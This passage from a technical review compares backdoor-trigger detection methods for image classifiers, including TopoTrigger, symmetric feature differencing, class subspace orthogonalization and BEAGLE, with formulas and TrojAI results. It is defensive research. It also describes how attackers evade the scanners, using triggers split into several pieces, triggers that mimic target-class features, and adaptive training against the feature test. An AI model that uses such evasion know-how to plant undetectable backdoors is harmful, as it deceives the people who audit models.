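For this mask, the loss is (0.6 − 0.2)², or 0.16. It depends on only two pixels, the lower peak and the low point where the regions meet. Its gradient is 0.8 at the peak and −0.8 at the low point. A gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the peak to 0.52 and raises the low point to 0.28, which cuts the loss to about 0.06. Once both reach 0.4, the mask has only one peak and the loss is zero. A two-dimensional mask works the same way, except that the regions meet at the highest pass between their peaks.

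In the example, the loss half fills the gap and half flattens the second peak. If the gap were ten pixels wide, raising one pixel in the middle would only create another small peak without connecting the regions. For regions far apart, the loss therefore works mostly by removing the weaker one, which may be slow if that region is solid. In a block of sixteen pixels at full strength, the gradient acts on only one pixel at a time, and the loss stays the same until all sixteen have been lowered.

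The loss also does not depend on the size of a stray region. Against an empty background, a single stray pixel at full strength adds 1, and so does a stray patch of a hundred pixels. The loss is therefore effective against scattered specks, but only if they are strong. A speck at 0.1 adds only 0.01, so a hundred of them add as much as one pixel at full strength. A faint, even mask over the whole image is a single region, so it adds nothing to this loss, just as it adds nothing to TABOR's smoothness penalty.

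Hu and colleagues cover that last case with a separate regularizer:

R(M) = average mask value + δx + δy

δx and δy are the standard deviations of the mask's horizontal and vertical position, with each pixel weighted by its mask value. Two equal clumps side by side, d pixels apart, have a δx of at least d/2, so this term discourages scattered masks even without the topological loss. A mask that covers the whole image also has a high spread.

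Neither penalty favours the true trigger over another compact region. If the strongest region early in the search is not the true trigger, the topological loss keeps it and suppresses the others, which may include the true trigger.

### Searching from the source class

TopoTrigger also changes the classification loss. Hu and colleagues take clean images of a class c and minimize the model's output for c, rather than raising the probability of a possible target class. The search therefore doesn't require specifying a target class, and it can find a backdoor that works on images from only one class. Neural Cleanse is badly suited to such backdoors because it looks for one pattern that works on images from many classes.

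The drawback is that an image can leave its class in many ways. Blurring the symbol on a stop sign may be enough, or adding a few strokes that make it look like a different sign, and the loss is low in either case. One search may settle on such a change and never reach the planted trigger. Hu and colleagues therefore run three searches for each class and add a diversity loss to the second and third:

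L_div = −Σ ‖M ⊙ Δ − Mⱼ ⊙ Δⱼ‖₂

The sum runs over the triggers already found, Mⱼ and Δⱼ. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the new trigger moves away from them. The full objective is the sum of the classification loss, L_div, 10·L_topo, and R.

This distance is a crude measure of difference. Suppose the first search returns a white 4 × 4 square in a wrong place. With colours from 0 to 1, the same square moved by one pixel is at a distance of 4.9. Moved by four or more pixels, it is at 9.8, the maximum for a white square of that size. The search could therefore return the same wrong pattern three times in three places if that pattern works anywhere in the image. The distance also depends on brightness. A black square has M ⊙ Δ equal to zero, so the diversity loss is the same for it as for no trigger at all.

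K-Arm, the scanner in which Tao, Shen and colleagues tested DualTanh, handles the same uncertainty by returning to unfinished searches instead of starting new ones. It runs more optimization steps on classes whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. Reese and colleagues show a TrojAI model in which the trigger for the true target class stayed larger than many others until the fifth round. A scan that stopped earlier and picked the smallest trigger would have identified the wrong class.

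### From candidates to a verdict

Three searches per class produce 75 candidates for a model with 25 classes, and most of them are wrong even if the model has a backdoor. Hu and colleagues leave the verdict to a small neural network, which they train on models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The network receives eleven numbers for each candidate:

- the final values of the classification loss and the diversity loss
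- the share of the image that the mask covers
- the mask's average position and spread, horizontally and vertically
- the topological loss, the number of connected regions, and the mean and standard deviation of their sizes

The network transforms each candidate's numbers separately, averages the results and converts the average into one score for the model. Averaging could obscure a single planted trigger among 75 candidates, but the network can learn to give ordinary candidates an output near zero before averaging.

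Unlike the anomaly index, TopoTrigger's network compares a model's triggers with those of hundreds of other models, from which it learns what backdoored models' triggers look like. A user with one downloaded model and some clean images would have to find or build similar models with known backdoors before training such a network.

*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (2022) describes a method that derives a trigger from one image, applies it to other images, and computes the entropy of the predicted classes. The entropy is zero if every image goes to the same class. For a planted trigger that works 99% of the time in a ten-class model, it is at most about 0.11 bits, compared with 3.3 bits if the predictions are spread evenly. This upper bound serves as the detection threshold, and because it comes from a formula, setting it requires no labelled models. However, a natural trigger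 that works on nearly every image would also fall below it.

### Detection results

Hu and colleagues generated 200 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them with square triggers, and used the first four rounds of TrojAI. The TrojAI models, about 1,000 per round, classify artificial traffic signs placed on photographs of roads. In round 1, each model has five classes, and the triggers are polygons that work on images from every class. Rounds 2 and 3 have up to 25 classes, add colour filters as triggers, and include backdoors that work on only one or two classes. Round 3 also uses adversarial training, which makes a model resistant to small malicious changes in its input. In round 4, every trigger makes the model classify images of one class as one other class, and a model can have several triggers.

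The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | TopoTrigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
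| TrojAI round 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

TopoTrigger's accuracy was between 89% and 92% on all six collections. TABOR's was between 51% and 70%, and Neural Cleanse's between 49% and 73%.

Neural Cleanse scored low in rounds 2 to 4 partly because of backdoors that work on only some classes. That can't explain its results in round 1, where every trigger works on all classes, or on the MNIST models, whose triggers are simple squares. Round 1 has five classes, so the median and the MAD are computed from only five norms, which may explain some of the failure there. The TABOR baseline may be a third-party reimplementation. Hu and colleagues say they used code from each method's authors, but the TABOR code they list comes from an account whose name matches none of TABOR's authors.

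The larger problem is that TopoTrigger was the only one of the three methods with a trained network. Hu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the models in each collection, about 800 per TrojAI round, and tested it on 10%. They also ran 500 rounds of automatic search for the network's settings and don't say whether they kept the test models out of that search. If they didn't, the results are somewhat too high.

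In an appendix, Hu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for round 4 by replacing the trained network with an outlier test based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), as in Neural Cleanse.

| Method, TrojAI round 4 | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.58 | 60% |
| TABOR | 0.52 | 55% |
| TopoTrigger, outlier test | 0.63 | 65% |
| TopoTrigger, trained network | 0.92 | 91% |

Without the trained network, TopoTrigger's lead over Neural Cleanse in AUC shrinks from 0.34 to 0.05. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that every method performs poorly in this setting and that part of their advantage comes from labelled models. They argue that defenders will have to learn from collections of such models anyway, because attacks keep improving.

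Labelled models aren't enough by themselves, though. The Universal Litmus Patterns baseline also learns from models known to be clean or backdoored. As Chen describes it, the method finds input images on which the two groups respond differently, without reconstructing any trigger. Its AUC on the four TrojAI rounds was between 0.48 and 0.55. The reconstructed triggers evidently contain useful information, but extracting most of it requires a trained network.

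It is less clear that the new losses are needed to get that information. Hu and colleagues quote K-Arm's published accuracy on the same four rounds as 90%, 89%, 91% and 89%, compared with 91%, 89%, 90% and 91% for TopoTrigger. K-Arm normally keeps the Neural Cleanse objective and improves how the search is divided among classes, yet it did about as well as TopoTrigger did with its topological and diversity losses and trained network. The two evaluations differ slightly in procedure, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

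### Removing each loss

Unlike Guo and colleagues, Hu and colleagues ran an ablation, removing each loss in turn on round 4 and varying the number of labelled models used to train the network. The table gives the AUC.

| Labelled models | Full method | Without topological loss | One search per class, no diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
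| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The topological loss adds between 0.03 and 0.06. With 800 models, the gain is 0.03, which is smaller than the standard deviation between test folds (0.04 to 0.06). But the loss helped at every training size tested, so it probably has some effect. It also shortens the search from about 50 iterations to 30.

Increasing the number of labelled models from 25 to 800 adds 0.15, more than either loss adds. This fits the TrojAI report's estimate of a ten-percentage-point gain for every tenfold increase in training models.

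The topological loss may help detect patch triggers more than its measured gain suggests, because it can't improve detection of models whose only trigger is a colour filter. Filters have no mask, so Hu and colleagues search for them separately. But the loss also makes triggers more compact in clean models. If scattered masks were more common in clean models, this would remove a difference that the trained network could have used. The regularizer R stayed in place throughout, so the ablation measures only what the topological loss adds to a penalty on spread.

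Removing the diversity loss also reduced the number of searches per class from three to one, and the AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.09. With two searches and 800 labelled models, the AUC was 0.89, halfway between the results for one and three. Hu and colleagues didn't run three searches from different random starting points without the diversity loss, so although several searches per class clearly help, the loss itself may contribute little.

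### Whether the triggers look right

Hu and colleagues conclude that their triggers are more compact and of better quality, and that this directly improves detection. They show pictures as evidence of the quality but report no precision, recall or F1, so readers can't compare their trigger fidelity with TABOR's.

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) provides an outside comparison, although it measures attack success rather than likeness. Sun and Kolter gave each method one clean image and the correct target class, tested the restored trigger on other images, and averaged the results over ten starting images. The last column is a simple baseline that uses gradient search to find a change to the image. It has no mask or penalty and limits only the change's total size.

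| True trigger | True trigger's success | Neural Cleanse | TopoTrigger | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 12.2% | 28.4% | 36.0% |
| Coloured square, 30 × 30 | 54.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% | 54.0% |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 99.3% | 0% | 0% | 84.1% |
| Single pixel | 79.7% | 0% | 4.4% | 84.9% |

TopoTrigger did better than Neural Cleanse on three of the four models, but its triggers were weak on all four, and the simple baseline beat both methods on every model. Using one image puts Neural Cleanse at a disadvantage, because it relies on many images to rule out patterns that work on only one. But limiting the mask to one compact region didn't make up for having only one image. On the single-pixel model, the baseline's change worked more often than the attacker's own pixel, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a recovered trigger resembles the real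 one.

### Triggers in several pieces

The topological loss assumes that "the trigger is a single component", as Chen's slides state. An attacker can easily violate this assumption, for example with a trigger made of four white 2 × 2 blocks, one in each corner of a 32 × 32 image. A perfect restoration of this trigger has three regions besides the most prominent one, so it adds 3 to the topological loss, or 30 after weighting.

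The search can avoid this penalty in two ways. It can keep only one block, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. One block would be enough if the model had learned to respond to each block separately, and the scan might then still detect the backdoor. If the model responds only to all four together, the search has to connect them. Three bridges, each one pixel wide and 28 pixels long, add 84 pixels to the original 16. Recall is then 1, but precision is 0.16 and F1 is 0.28. The regularizer R also penalizes this solution, because the mask stretches across the whole image.

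Hu and colleagues report no test with a trigger of this kind. Round 4 includes models with several triggers, but each trigger works by itself, and the search only has to find one. A trigger of many faint specks spread over the image would be harder still, because its pattern might consist of hundreds of regions. Hu and colleagues handle one kind of image-wide trigger, colour filters, with a separate search, and they propose adding another search, with its own inputs to the trained network, for each new kind. The defender therefore has to anticipate the kind of trigger the attacker used.

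## Separating planted triggers from features of the target class (2021 to 2026)

A compact patch can change a classifier's prediction without any backdoor if it looks like part of a real object. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a 25 × 25 patch for a clean ImageNet classifier that resembles the eye and beak of a junco, a small songbird. When they pasted it into the top left corner of hummingbird photographs, the model classified 78% of them as juncos. The patch is small, solid and connected, so its size penalty, smoothness penalty and topological loss are all low.

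Researchers have tried two main ways to distinguish such a patch from a planted one. Liu and colleagues examine the restored trigger after an unmodified search, while a later method, class subspace orthogonalization, adds a penalty to the search.

### Natural triggers in clean models

Natural triggers come from the differences between classes and are smallest where two classes look alike. One clean model in TrojAI round 2 has two classes of blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS returned a patch resembling the target class's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as backdoored. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round have natural triggers that are hard to distinguish from planted ones.

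A limit on trigger size doesn't solve this, because the planted polygons in the same round range from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS return triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Tao and colleagues looked for natural triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet, 40 of them image classifiers for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. They found at least one in every model and 315 in total, while existing scanners found at most 65. The total isn't a count of small patches, since it includes triggers for language models and patterns that change from image to image. Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data, but also to the model's architecture and training procedure.

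Whether a natural trigger counts as an error depends on the purpose of the scan. Tao and colleagues point out that an attacker with a copy of the model can find a natural trigger and use it without poisoning anything. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues similarly describe "natural Trojans" as shortcuts learned from the training data, such as always associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Liu and colleagues want scanners to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones, because the people who trained a clean model have done nothing wrong and because the two need different repairs.

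A small experiment in *EX-RAY* is evidence against Guo and colleagues' expectation that ordinary defensive training would remove most natural triggers. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on images stamped with the restored triggers, using the same budget for each. The average trigger size rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points, against 1.0). Tao and colleagues report better results with their retraining method, which removed the natural triggers they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

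### Comparing features after the search

Symmetric feature differencing, a test by Liu and colleagues, checks whether a trigger that moves images from a source class v to a class t works through the same internal features that normally separate v from t. ABS or Neural Cleanse first restores the trigger.

The test splits the network at an inner layer, usually near the end. Let g(x) be the feature maps that the first part computes for an image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns feature maps into a class. A feature mask S has one value between 0 and 1 for each map and says how much of that map to swap between two images. For an image xᵥ of the source class and an image xₜ of class t, the swap should exchange the predictions:

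h(g(xᵥ) ⊙ (1 − S) + g(xₜ) ⊙ S) = t

h(g(xₜ) ⊙ (1 − S) + g(xᵥ) ⊙ S) = v

If S is 1 everywhere, the swap exchanges all the features, so both conditions hold for any two images that the model classifies correctly. The search starts with this S and looks for the one with the smallest sum that satisfies both conditions. Its loss is that sum plus the cross-entropy for each condition. Each cross-entropy has a large weight while it is above a threshold and a small one otherwise, so the search satisfies the conditions first and then shrinks S. With m images of each class, it uses m random pairs instead of all m² pairs.

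In the published version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) use faces to explain the minimum. If swapping two people's noses is enough to swap their identities, only the nose counts as a distinguishing feature, even though swapping both their noses and mouths would also work.

The method computes two of these masks. S₁ separates clean source images from clean images of class t, and S₂ separates clean source images from the same images with the restored trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

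Σ min(S₁, S₂) > β · min(Σ S₁, Σ S₂)

Suppose the layer has five feature maps, β is 0.8, and S₁ is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1). If S₂ is (0, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.6), the overlap is 1.5. The smaller mask also sums to 1.5, so the trigger counts as natural. If S₂ is (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0), the overlap is 0.2 and the smaller sum is 2, so the trigger looks planted. A model counts as clean if all its restored triggers are natural.

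Because the test compares the overlap with the smaller mask, it is more likely to classify a trigger as natural when S₁ is large. If S₁ were 1 everywhere, it would classify every trigger as natural. The test is therefore more likely to miss a planted trigger when the model needs many features to tell the two classes apart.

Two runs of the search can also produce different masks with the same effect. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second check, which uses each mask in the other's place. The trigger also counts as natural if S₁ exchanges the predictions between clean and stamped source images and S₂ exchanges them between the two classes, with more than 80% success in every direction.

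Both swap conditions matter because a trigger can work by weakening features of the source class instead of adding features of class t. A mask that satisfies only the first condition leaves out the features whose loss would cause the misclassification. In one clean TrojAI model, the trigger looked like the symbol of class t, but the two one-sided masks shared only one feature map. The symmetric masks for that trigger overlapped heavily.

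### Fewer false alarms, more missed backdoors

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results from adding the test to two scanners. It covers only patch triggers, and the clean models come from the same collection.

| Scanner and models | Clean models flagged | With the test | Backdoored models found | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, TrojAI round 2 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
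| ABS, TrojAI round 3 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| ABS, TrojAI round 4 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| ABS, ImageNet | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |
| Neural Cleanse, TrojAI round 2 | 332 of 552 | 73 | 180 of 276 | 127 |

(For Neural Cleanse, the paper prints a total of 252 backdoored models and two different sets of accuracy figures. The set in its table, 48.3% without the test and 73.2% with it, fits 276 models.)

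On its own, Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the clean models and 65% of the backdoored ones, so its verdict here barely distinguished the two. Adding the test lowered these rates to 13% and 46%. This separated the models better, but the scan then missed more than half of the backdoors.

With ABS, the number of missed backdoors rose from 22 to 78 in round 2 and from 6 to 38 in round 4, though Liu and colleagues describe the loss of detections as small. These misses have less effect on their accuracy figures because clean models outnumber backdoored ones by at least two to one. Accuracy with ABS rose by 17 percentage points in each of rounds 2 and 3 and by 42 in round 4. If the clean and backdoored groups had equal weight, the gains would be about 8, 9 and 19 points.

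The baseline also makes the test look more effective. Liu and colleagues set generous limits on trigger size so that ABS would miss few planted triggers, knowing that this would produce many false alarms for the test to remove. Someone using ABS alone would probably choose stricter limits. In round 4, ABS had only two to five clean images per class, which made it easy to find patterns that worked on all of them by chance.

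Simpler comparisons of internal features achieved much of the same gain. One estimates how important each neuron is by blocking parts of the input, then compares the most important neurons for stamped images with those for images of class t. It raised accuracy in round 2 from 71.0% to 84.7%, compared with 88.3% for the full method. The one-sided versions of the swap reached 82.4% and 83.3%, so symmetry added five to six points.

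The test adds about 95 seconds per model to the 337 that ABS takes. It doesn't alter the trigger the scanner restored, so trigger fidelity stays the same.

### Penalizing class features during the search

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) change the objective using class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). They observe that the attacker's target class has two sources of evidence in a scan, its own features and the planted trigger, while the other classes have only their own features. If the search cannot use a class's own features, it should find very little for the other classes, but the planted trigger still works for the target.

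Suppose a linear classifier uses a feature vector with two numbers. The first measures a class's own features, and the second measures the attacker's white square. The classifier computes a class's score by multiplying each number by the class's weight for it and adding the results. The target class has weights (3, 2), where the 3 comes from ordinary training images and the 2 from poisoned ones. Another class has no backdoor but unusually strong features of its own, and its weights are (4, 0).

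A scan that looks for the highest score over all feature vectors of length 1 gets √13, or about 3.6, for the target class and 4 for the other, so it flags the wrong class. If the scan uses only vectors at right angles to the class's own features, which point along (1, 0), then only (0, 1) and (0, −1) are left, and the best score is 2 for the target class and 0 for the other.

Yang and colleagues prove the same result for linear classifiers with any number of features. They assume that each class's weight vector is a sum of its training examples with non-negative coefficients, and that the target class's sum also includes a poisoned example. Any vector orthogonal to all the clean examples of a class without a backdoor then has a score of exactly zero for that class. For the target class, such a vector's score depends only on the part of the poisoned example that no combination of clean examples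 can produce. The practical method uses a penalty instead of a strict constraint because the argument requires at least one direction orthogonal to the clean examples, and because deep networks are not linear.

The method first estimates each class's own features from ten clean images. Let a(x) be the output of the last convolutional layer for an image x, and let c be the rest of the network. For a class y, the method looks for a feature mask v with values between 0 and 1 that minimizes

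average over clean images x of class y of [ℓ(c(a(x) ⊙ v), y) − ℓ(c(a(x) ⊙ (1 − v)), y)]

The first loss is low if the features v keeps are enough to recognize the class, and the second is high if the remaining features are not enough.

Trigger inversion then runs with an additional penalty. For a stamped image x′, it is

C(x′) = average over clean images z of class y of max(0, cos(a(x′), v ⊙ a(z)))

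The cosine is 1 if two feature vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the two-number example, a stamped image with features (0.6, 0.8) has a penalty of 0.6, and one with features (0, 1) has none. An image with features (−0.6, 0.8) also has none, because the maximum replaces negative cosines with zero. Without the maximum, the objective would reward moving away from the class's features.

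With this penalty, the Neural Cleanse objective becomes

average over clean images x of other classes of [ℓ(f(x′), y) + μ · C(x′)] + λ · ‖M‖₁

Yang and colleagues set the new weight μ to 0.01. Since the cosine can't exceed 1, the penalty adds at most 0.01 per image, about as much as the classification loss rises when the probability of class y drops from 0.99 to 0.98. This is too weak to stop a natural trigger from working, so the penalty only steers the search among triggers that already work. The scan still evaluates each class by the size of its mask.

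Part of the penalty is also unrelated to the trigger, because a(x′) describes the whole stamped image. In CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor, clean images of the source classes had an average cosine similarity of 0.39 with the target class's features, compared with 0.56 for the target class's own images. Dogs, cats and horses, for example, all have eyes and legs. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to language models and based the penalty on the change that the trigger causes in the features, which removes most of this problem.

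### What the penalty did for Neural Cleanse

Yang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and the first 40 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. On each dataset they trained ten clean models and ten backdoored models per attack. They scanned every model five times from different random starts, and counted a detection only if the scan also identified the right target class. The table covers the small-patch attacks that work on images from every class. BadNets here uses a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixel patch of random colours, and the faint patch is 3 × 3 pixels blended into the image at 20% strength.

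| | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean models flagged | 28% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets detected | 90% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, faint patch detected | 82% | 100% |
| GTSRB, clean models flagged | 38% | 26% |
| GTSRB, BadNets detected | 72% | 82% |
| GTSRB, faint patch detected | 54% | 90% |
| TinyImageNet, clean models flagged | 90% | 72% |
| TinyImageNet, BadNets detected | 100% | 100% |
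| TinyImageNet, faint patch detected | 86% | 100% |

Detection improved in every row where improvement was possible, most of all for the faint patch on GTSRB. This fits the theory, since a weak trigger is hardest to distinguish from strong class features.

False alarms changed less than one would expect from a penalty aimed at natural triggers. They fell on two datasets and rose on CIFAR-10 by one scan out of 50. On TinyImageNet the scan still flagged 72% of clean models, so its perfect detection there means little. Each setting also had only ten models, and five scans of the same model are not independent, so one or two models could account for a difference of 10 or 12 points.

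The gains were smaller or absent for backdoors that work on images from only one class. With a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, detection fell from 94% to 90%. Yang and colleagues also designed a harder attack, in which the attacker stamps the trigger on images from other classes but leaves their labels correct, so the model learns to ignore the trigger on those classes. Detection of that attack rose from 48% to 66%.

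The low false-alarm rates that Yang and colleagues emphasize come from a different scanner, MMBD, which has no mask or size penalty. It searches all possible input images for the one that gives a class the largest lead over the runner-up. With CSO, the share of clean models that MMBD flagged fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on GTSRB and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. CSO may have helped MMBD more consistently than Neural Cleanse because class features affect MMBD's score directly, but affect Neural Cleanse's score only through the size of the mask.

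The ablations also use MMBD. On CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor from one source class to one target class, allowing negative cosines cut the detection rate from 96% to 70%. Using one feature mask for all classes instead of one per class lowered the rate to 88%. Yang and colleagues don't report precision, recall or F1 for the triggers that Neural Cleanse restored. The penalty could raise precision by removing pixels that look like the target class, but nobody has measured whether it does.

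### Features of the source image and of the target class

TABOR's R3, an earlier attempt to exclude natural triggers, penalises triggers that cover the object in the source image, regardless of the target class's features. The junco patch sits in a corner and leaves the hummingbird in full view, so its R3 penalty would be low. R4, which rewards a trigger that works on a black background, may even favour the beak.

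*Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024), which proposes a rival detector, reports many false alarms for TABOR and attributes them to small natural features that behave like triggers. The comparison deserves some caution because it comes from a competitor, but one would expect this kind of error from R3 and R4.

CSO, conversely, can fail to penalize a natural trigger that works by hiding or disturbing the source object, because its penalty depends on features of the target class. Symmetric feature differencing covers both cases in principle, because it swaps features in both directions. But it runs only after the search, so if the search returns a natural trigger for the right class and misses the planted one, the test will classify the model as clean.

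### When the planted trigger looks like the target class

All these methods assume that a planted trigger differs from the features of its target class, but an attacker can choose one that doesn't. In the two-number example, suppose the poisoned images add (2, 0) to the target class's weights instead of (0, 2), so the weights are (5, 0). An ordinary scan gives the target class a score of 5, the highest of any class, and flags it. A scan that excludes the class's own features gives it a score of 0 and misses the backdoor.

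In one backdoored TrojAI model that Liu and colleagues tested, the planted trigger happened to share features with the source and target classes. The classes differed mainly in the colour of the sign's border, red in one and white in the other, and the trigger was a red polygon. ABS restored a trigger, but the test passed the model as clean because the restored trigger used the same features as the two classes. The test made the opposite error on a clean model whose two classes were nearly identical. Almost any small disturbance could turn one class into the other, so the restored trigger resembled neither and looked planted.

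Liu and colleagues also tested a deliberate attack on the scan. While training a CIFAR-10 model with an 8 × 8 trigger, they added a loss that made the internal features of stamped images resemble those of the target class. At the strongest usable setting, the trigger still worked on 97% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 82%. The scan still flagged the backdoored model, but it also flagged 13 of 20 clean ones. The attack doesn't change clean models, so they presumably had to adjust the scan's settings to keep catching the backdoor. A careful user might notice the backdoored model's lower accuracy.

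Yang and colleagues tested a case closer to the worst one, with dog as the target class on CIFAR-10 and a 16 × 16 picture of a dog's face as the trigger. For each poisoned training image, they cut a random 8 × 8 piece from the face and blended it in at strengths from 20% to 80%. At 80%, stamped images had an average cosine of 0.64 with the dog class's features, almost the same as the 0.67 between real dog images. The penalty should have hidden this backdoor, yet MMBD with CSO detected it in 90% of scans, compared with 100% at strengths up to 50%.

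They don't explain this result. The network may have memorized details of that one dog's face that the ten clean dog images didn't contain, which would have left part of the trigger outside the penalized directions. They also give no figure for MMBD without the penalty on these models, so we can't tell from the drop from 100% to 90% how much the penalty reduced detection.

They did not repeat the experiment with Neural Cleanse, where the result could differ. If the penalty makes the search avoid dog-like pixels, the true trigger may need a larger mask, which would make the target class look more like the others. The effect might be slight at a weight of 0.01, but a heavier penalty would increase this risk while removing natural triggers more thoroughly.

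The same difficulty applies to learned shortcuts. CSO takes a class's features from clean images, so if most pictures of cows show grass, grass counts as a feature of cows. The penalty would then discourage a patch of grass as a trigger. That is correct when scanning only for planted backdoors, but the patch would still fool the model, and a user worried about such patches would have to search without the penalty.

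## Objectives for triggers that are not small patches (2022 to 2026)

The methods so far mostly search for a pattern pasted onto an image. An attacker can also use a slight warp, a colour filter or faint noise as the trigger, and each of these changes nearly every pixel. Starting in 2022, researchers changed what they searched for as well as the penalties, often by adding conditions on the network's internal features.

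### What a mask and a pattern can't express

The stamping formula moves each pixel part of the way towards a fixed colour. Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in two images. A warp replaces it with a blend of its neighbours, so it might become 120 in the image with brighter neighbours and 80 in the image with darker ones. The stamping formula gives both pixels the same new value, because it uses the same M and Δ for both images. No mask and pattern can therefore reproduce a warp, whatever penalties the search uses.

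A filter that reduces contrast, such as x′ = 0.8x + 20, does fit the formula, with a mask value of 0.2 and a pattern value of 100 at every pixel. One that increases contrast, such as x′ = 1.2x − 20, would need a mask value of −0.2, which the search doesn't allow.

Even when a trigger fits the formula, the penalties work poorly. On a 32 × 32 image, the mask for the first filter has an L1 norm of 205, compared with 16 for the white square. A clean class with a natural trigger of 60 pixels would therefore look more suspicious than the target class. TABOR's smoothness penalty and the topological loss are both zero for the filter's mask, as for any uniform mask, so they don't help the search find the right one.

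Faint noise has a similar problem with size. Shifting mid-grey pixels by 4 levels out of 255 requires mask values of about 0.03, which gives a norm of 32 on a 32 × 32 image but about 1,570 on a 224 × 224 image. If the noise is stronger at some pixels, the mask also has many small peaks, and both the smoothness penalty and the topological loss push the search to flatten them.

### Scanners outside the attack they assume

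*BEAGLE* tested scanners on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each of five kinds of trigger. The table gives detection accuracy, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Scanner | Patch, all classes | Patch, one source class | Nashville filter | Toaster filter | WaNet warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 88% | 53% | 55% | 45% | 65% |
| ABS, patch setting | 93% | 83% | 68% | 58% | 65% |
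| ABS, filter setting | 80% | 58% | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| BEAGLE | 98% | 90% | 93% | 88% | 95% |

For filter triggers, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a single linear transformation of the image. This works for the Nashville filter, which mainly shifts the values in a colour channel. The Toaster filter doesn't fit this form, so an objective designed for filters can still fail on some of them.

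For one ImageNet model with a WaNet backdoor, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger so large that it resembled a natural trigger, such as a cat pasted over the picture. *BEAGLE* attributes such failures to the shape of the loss. Ordinary images of the target class occupy a large region of the input space, while triggered images occupy a small, isolated one, so the gradient from a clean image tends to lead to the large region. The paper illustrates this with a sketch of the loss surface but does not measure it.

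BEAGLE avoids the problem by starting from about ten images per model that already contain the trigger. It separates each one into a clean image and a trigger, then derives penalties from the triggers it has seen. For the polygon patches in TrojAI, it used 20 backdoored models and replaced the size penalty with

0 if ‖M‖₁ is between 1,033 and 1,600, and 100 · |‖M‖₁ − 1,317| otherwise

The objective keeps the mask, pattern and classification loss of Neural Cleanse, but a smaller trigger no longer always scores better. In TrojAI round 2, this change and similar penalties on position reduced Neural Cleanse's false alarms from 85 to 21 of 552 clean models, but increased missed backdoors from 7 to 16 of 92. The scan needs only clean images, but someone must first have found examples of the same kind of attack.

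For whole-image triggers, BEAGLE drops the mask and computes each new colour value as a weighted sum of the original values in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, plus a constant. The weights differ by position. This form can represent a small warp, which blends neighbouring pixels, but the search has 30,720 variables for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4,096 for a mask and pattern.

A transformation this flexible can also fool clean models. When ABS used BEAGLE's objective, the restored transformations worked on an average of 80% of images in clean models, compared with 94% in backdoored ones. The scan used a cutoff of 88%, so the margin was small. Even so, the objective raised ABS's detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 models with WaNet backdoors from 58% to 93%.

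### FeatureRE: a mask on internal features

In 2022, *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* by Wang, Mei and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Neural Cleanse) moved the mask from the image to the network's internal features. Their method, FeatureRE, is based on the observation that a backdoor works whatever else is in the picture. Some internal features should therefore take nearly the same values in every triggered image, even if the trigger changes each image's pixels differently.

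Suppose a network has two features. The first varies with the picture, and the second equals 5 whenever the trigger is present. Three triggered images might have the features (1, 5), (3, 5) and (−2, 5), which all lie on the line where the second feature is 5. With more features, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface in feature space.

As in class subspace orthogonalization, let a(x) be the output of the last convolutional layer, c the rest of the network and v a feature mask. FeatureRE uses a second neural network T to alter the image, so x′ = T(x). It minimizes, over T and v,

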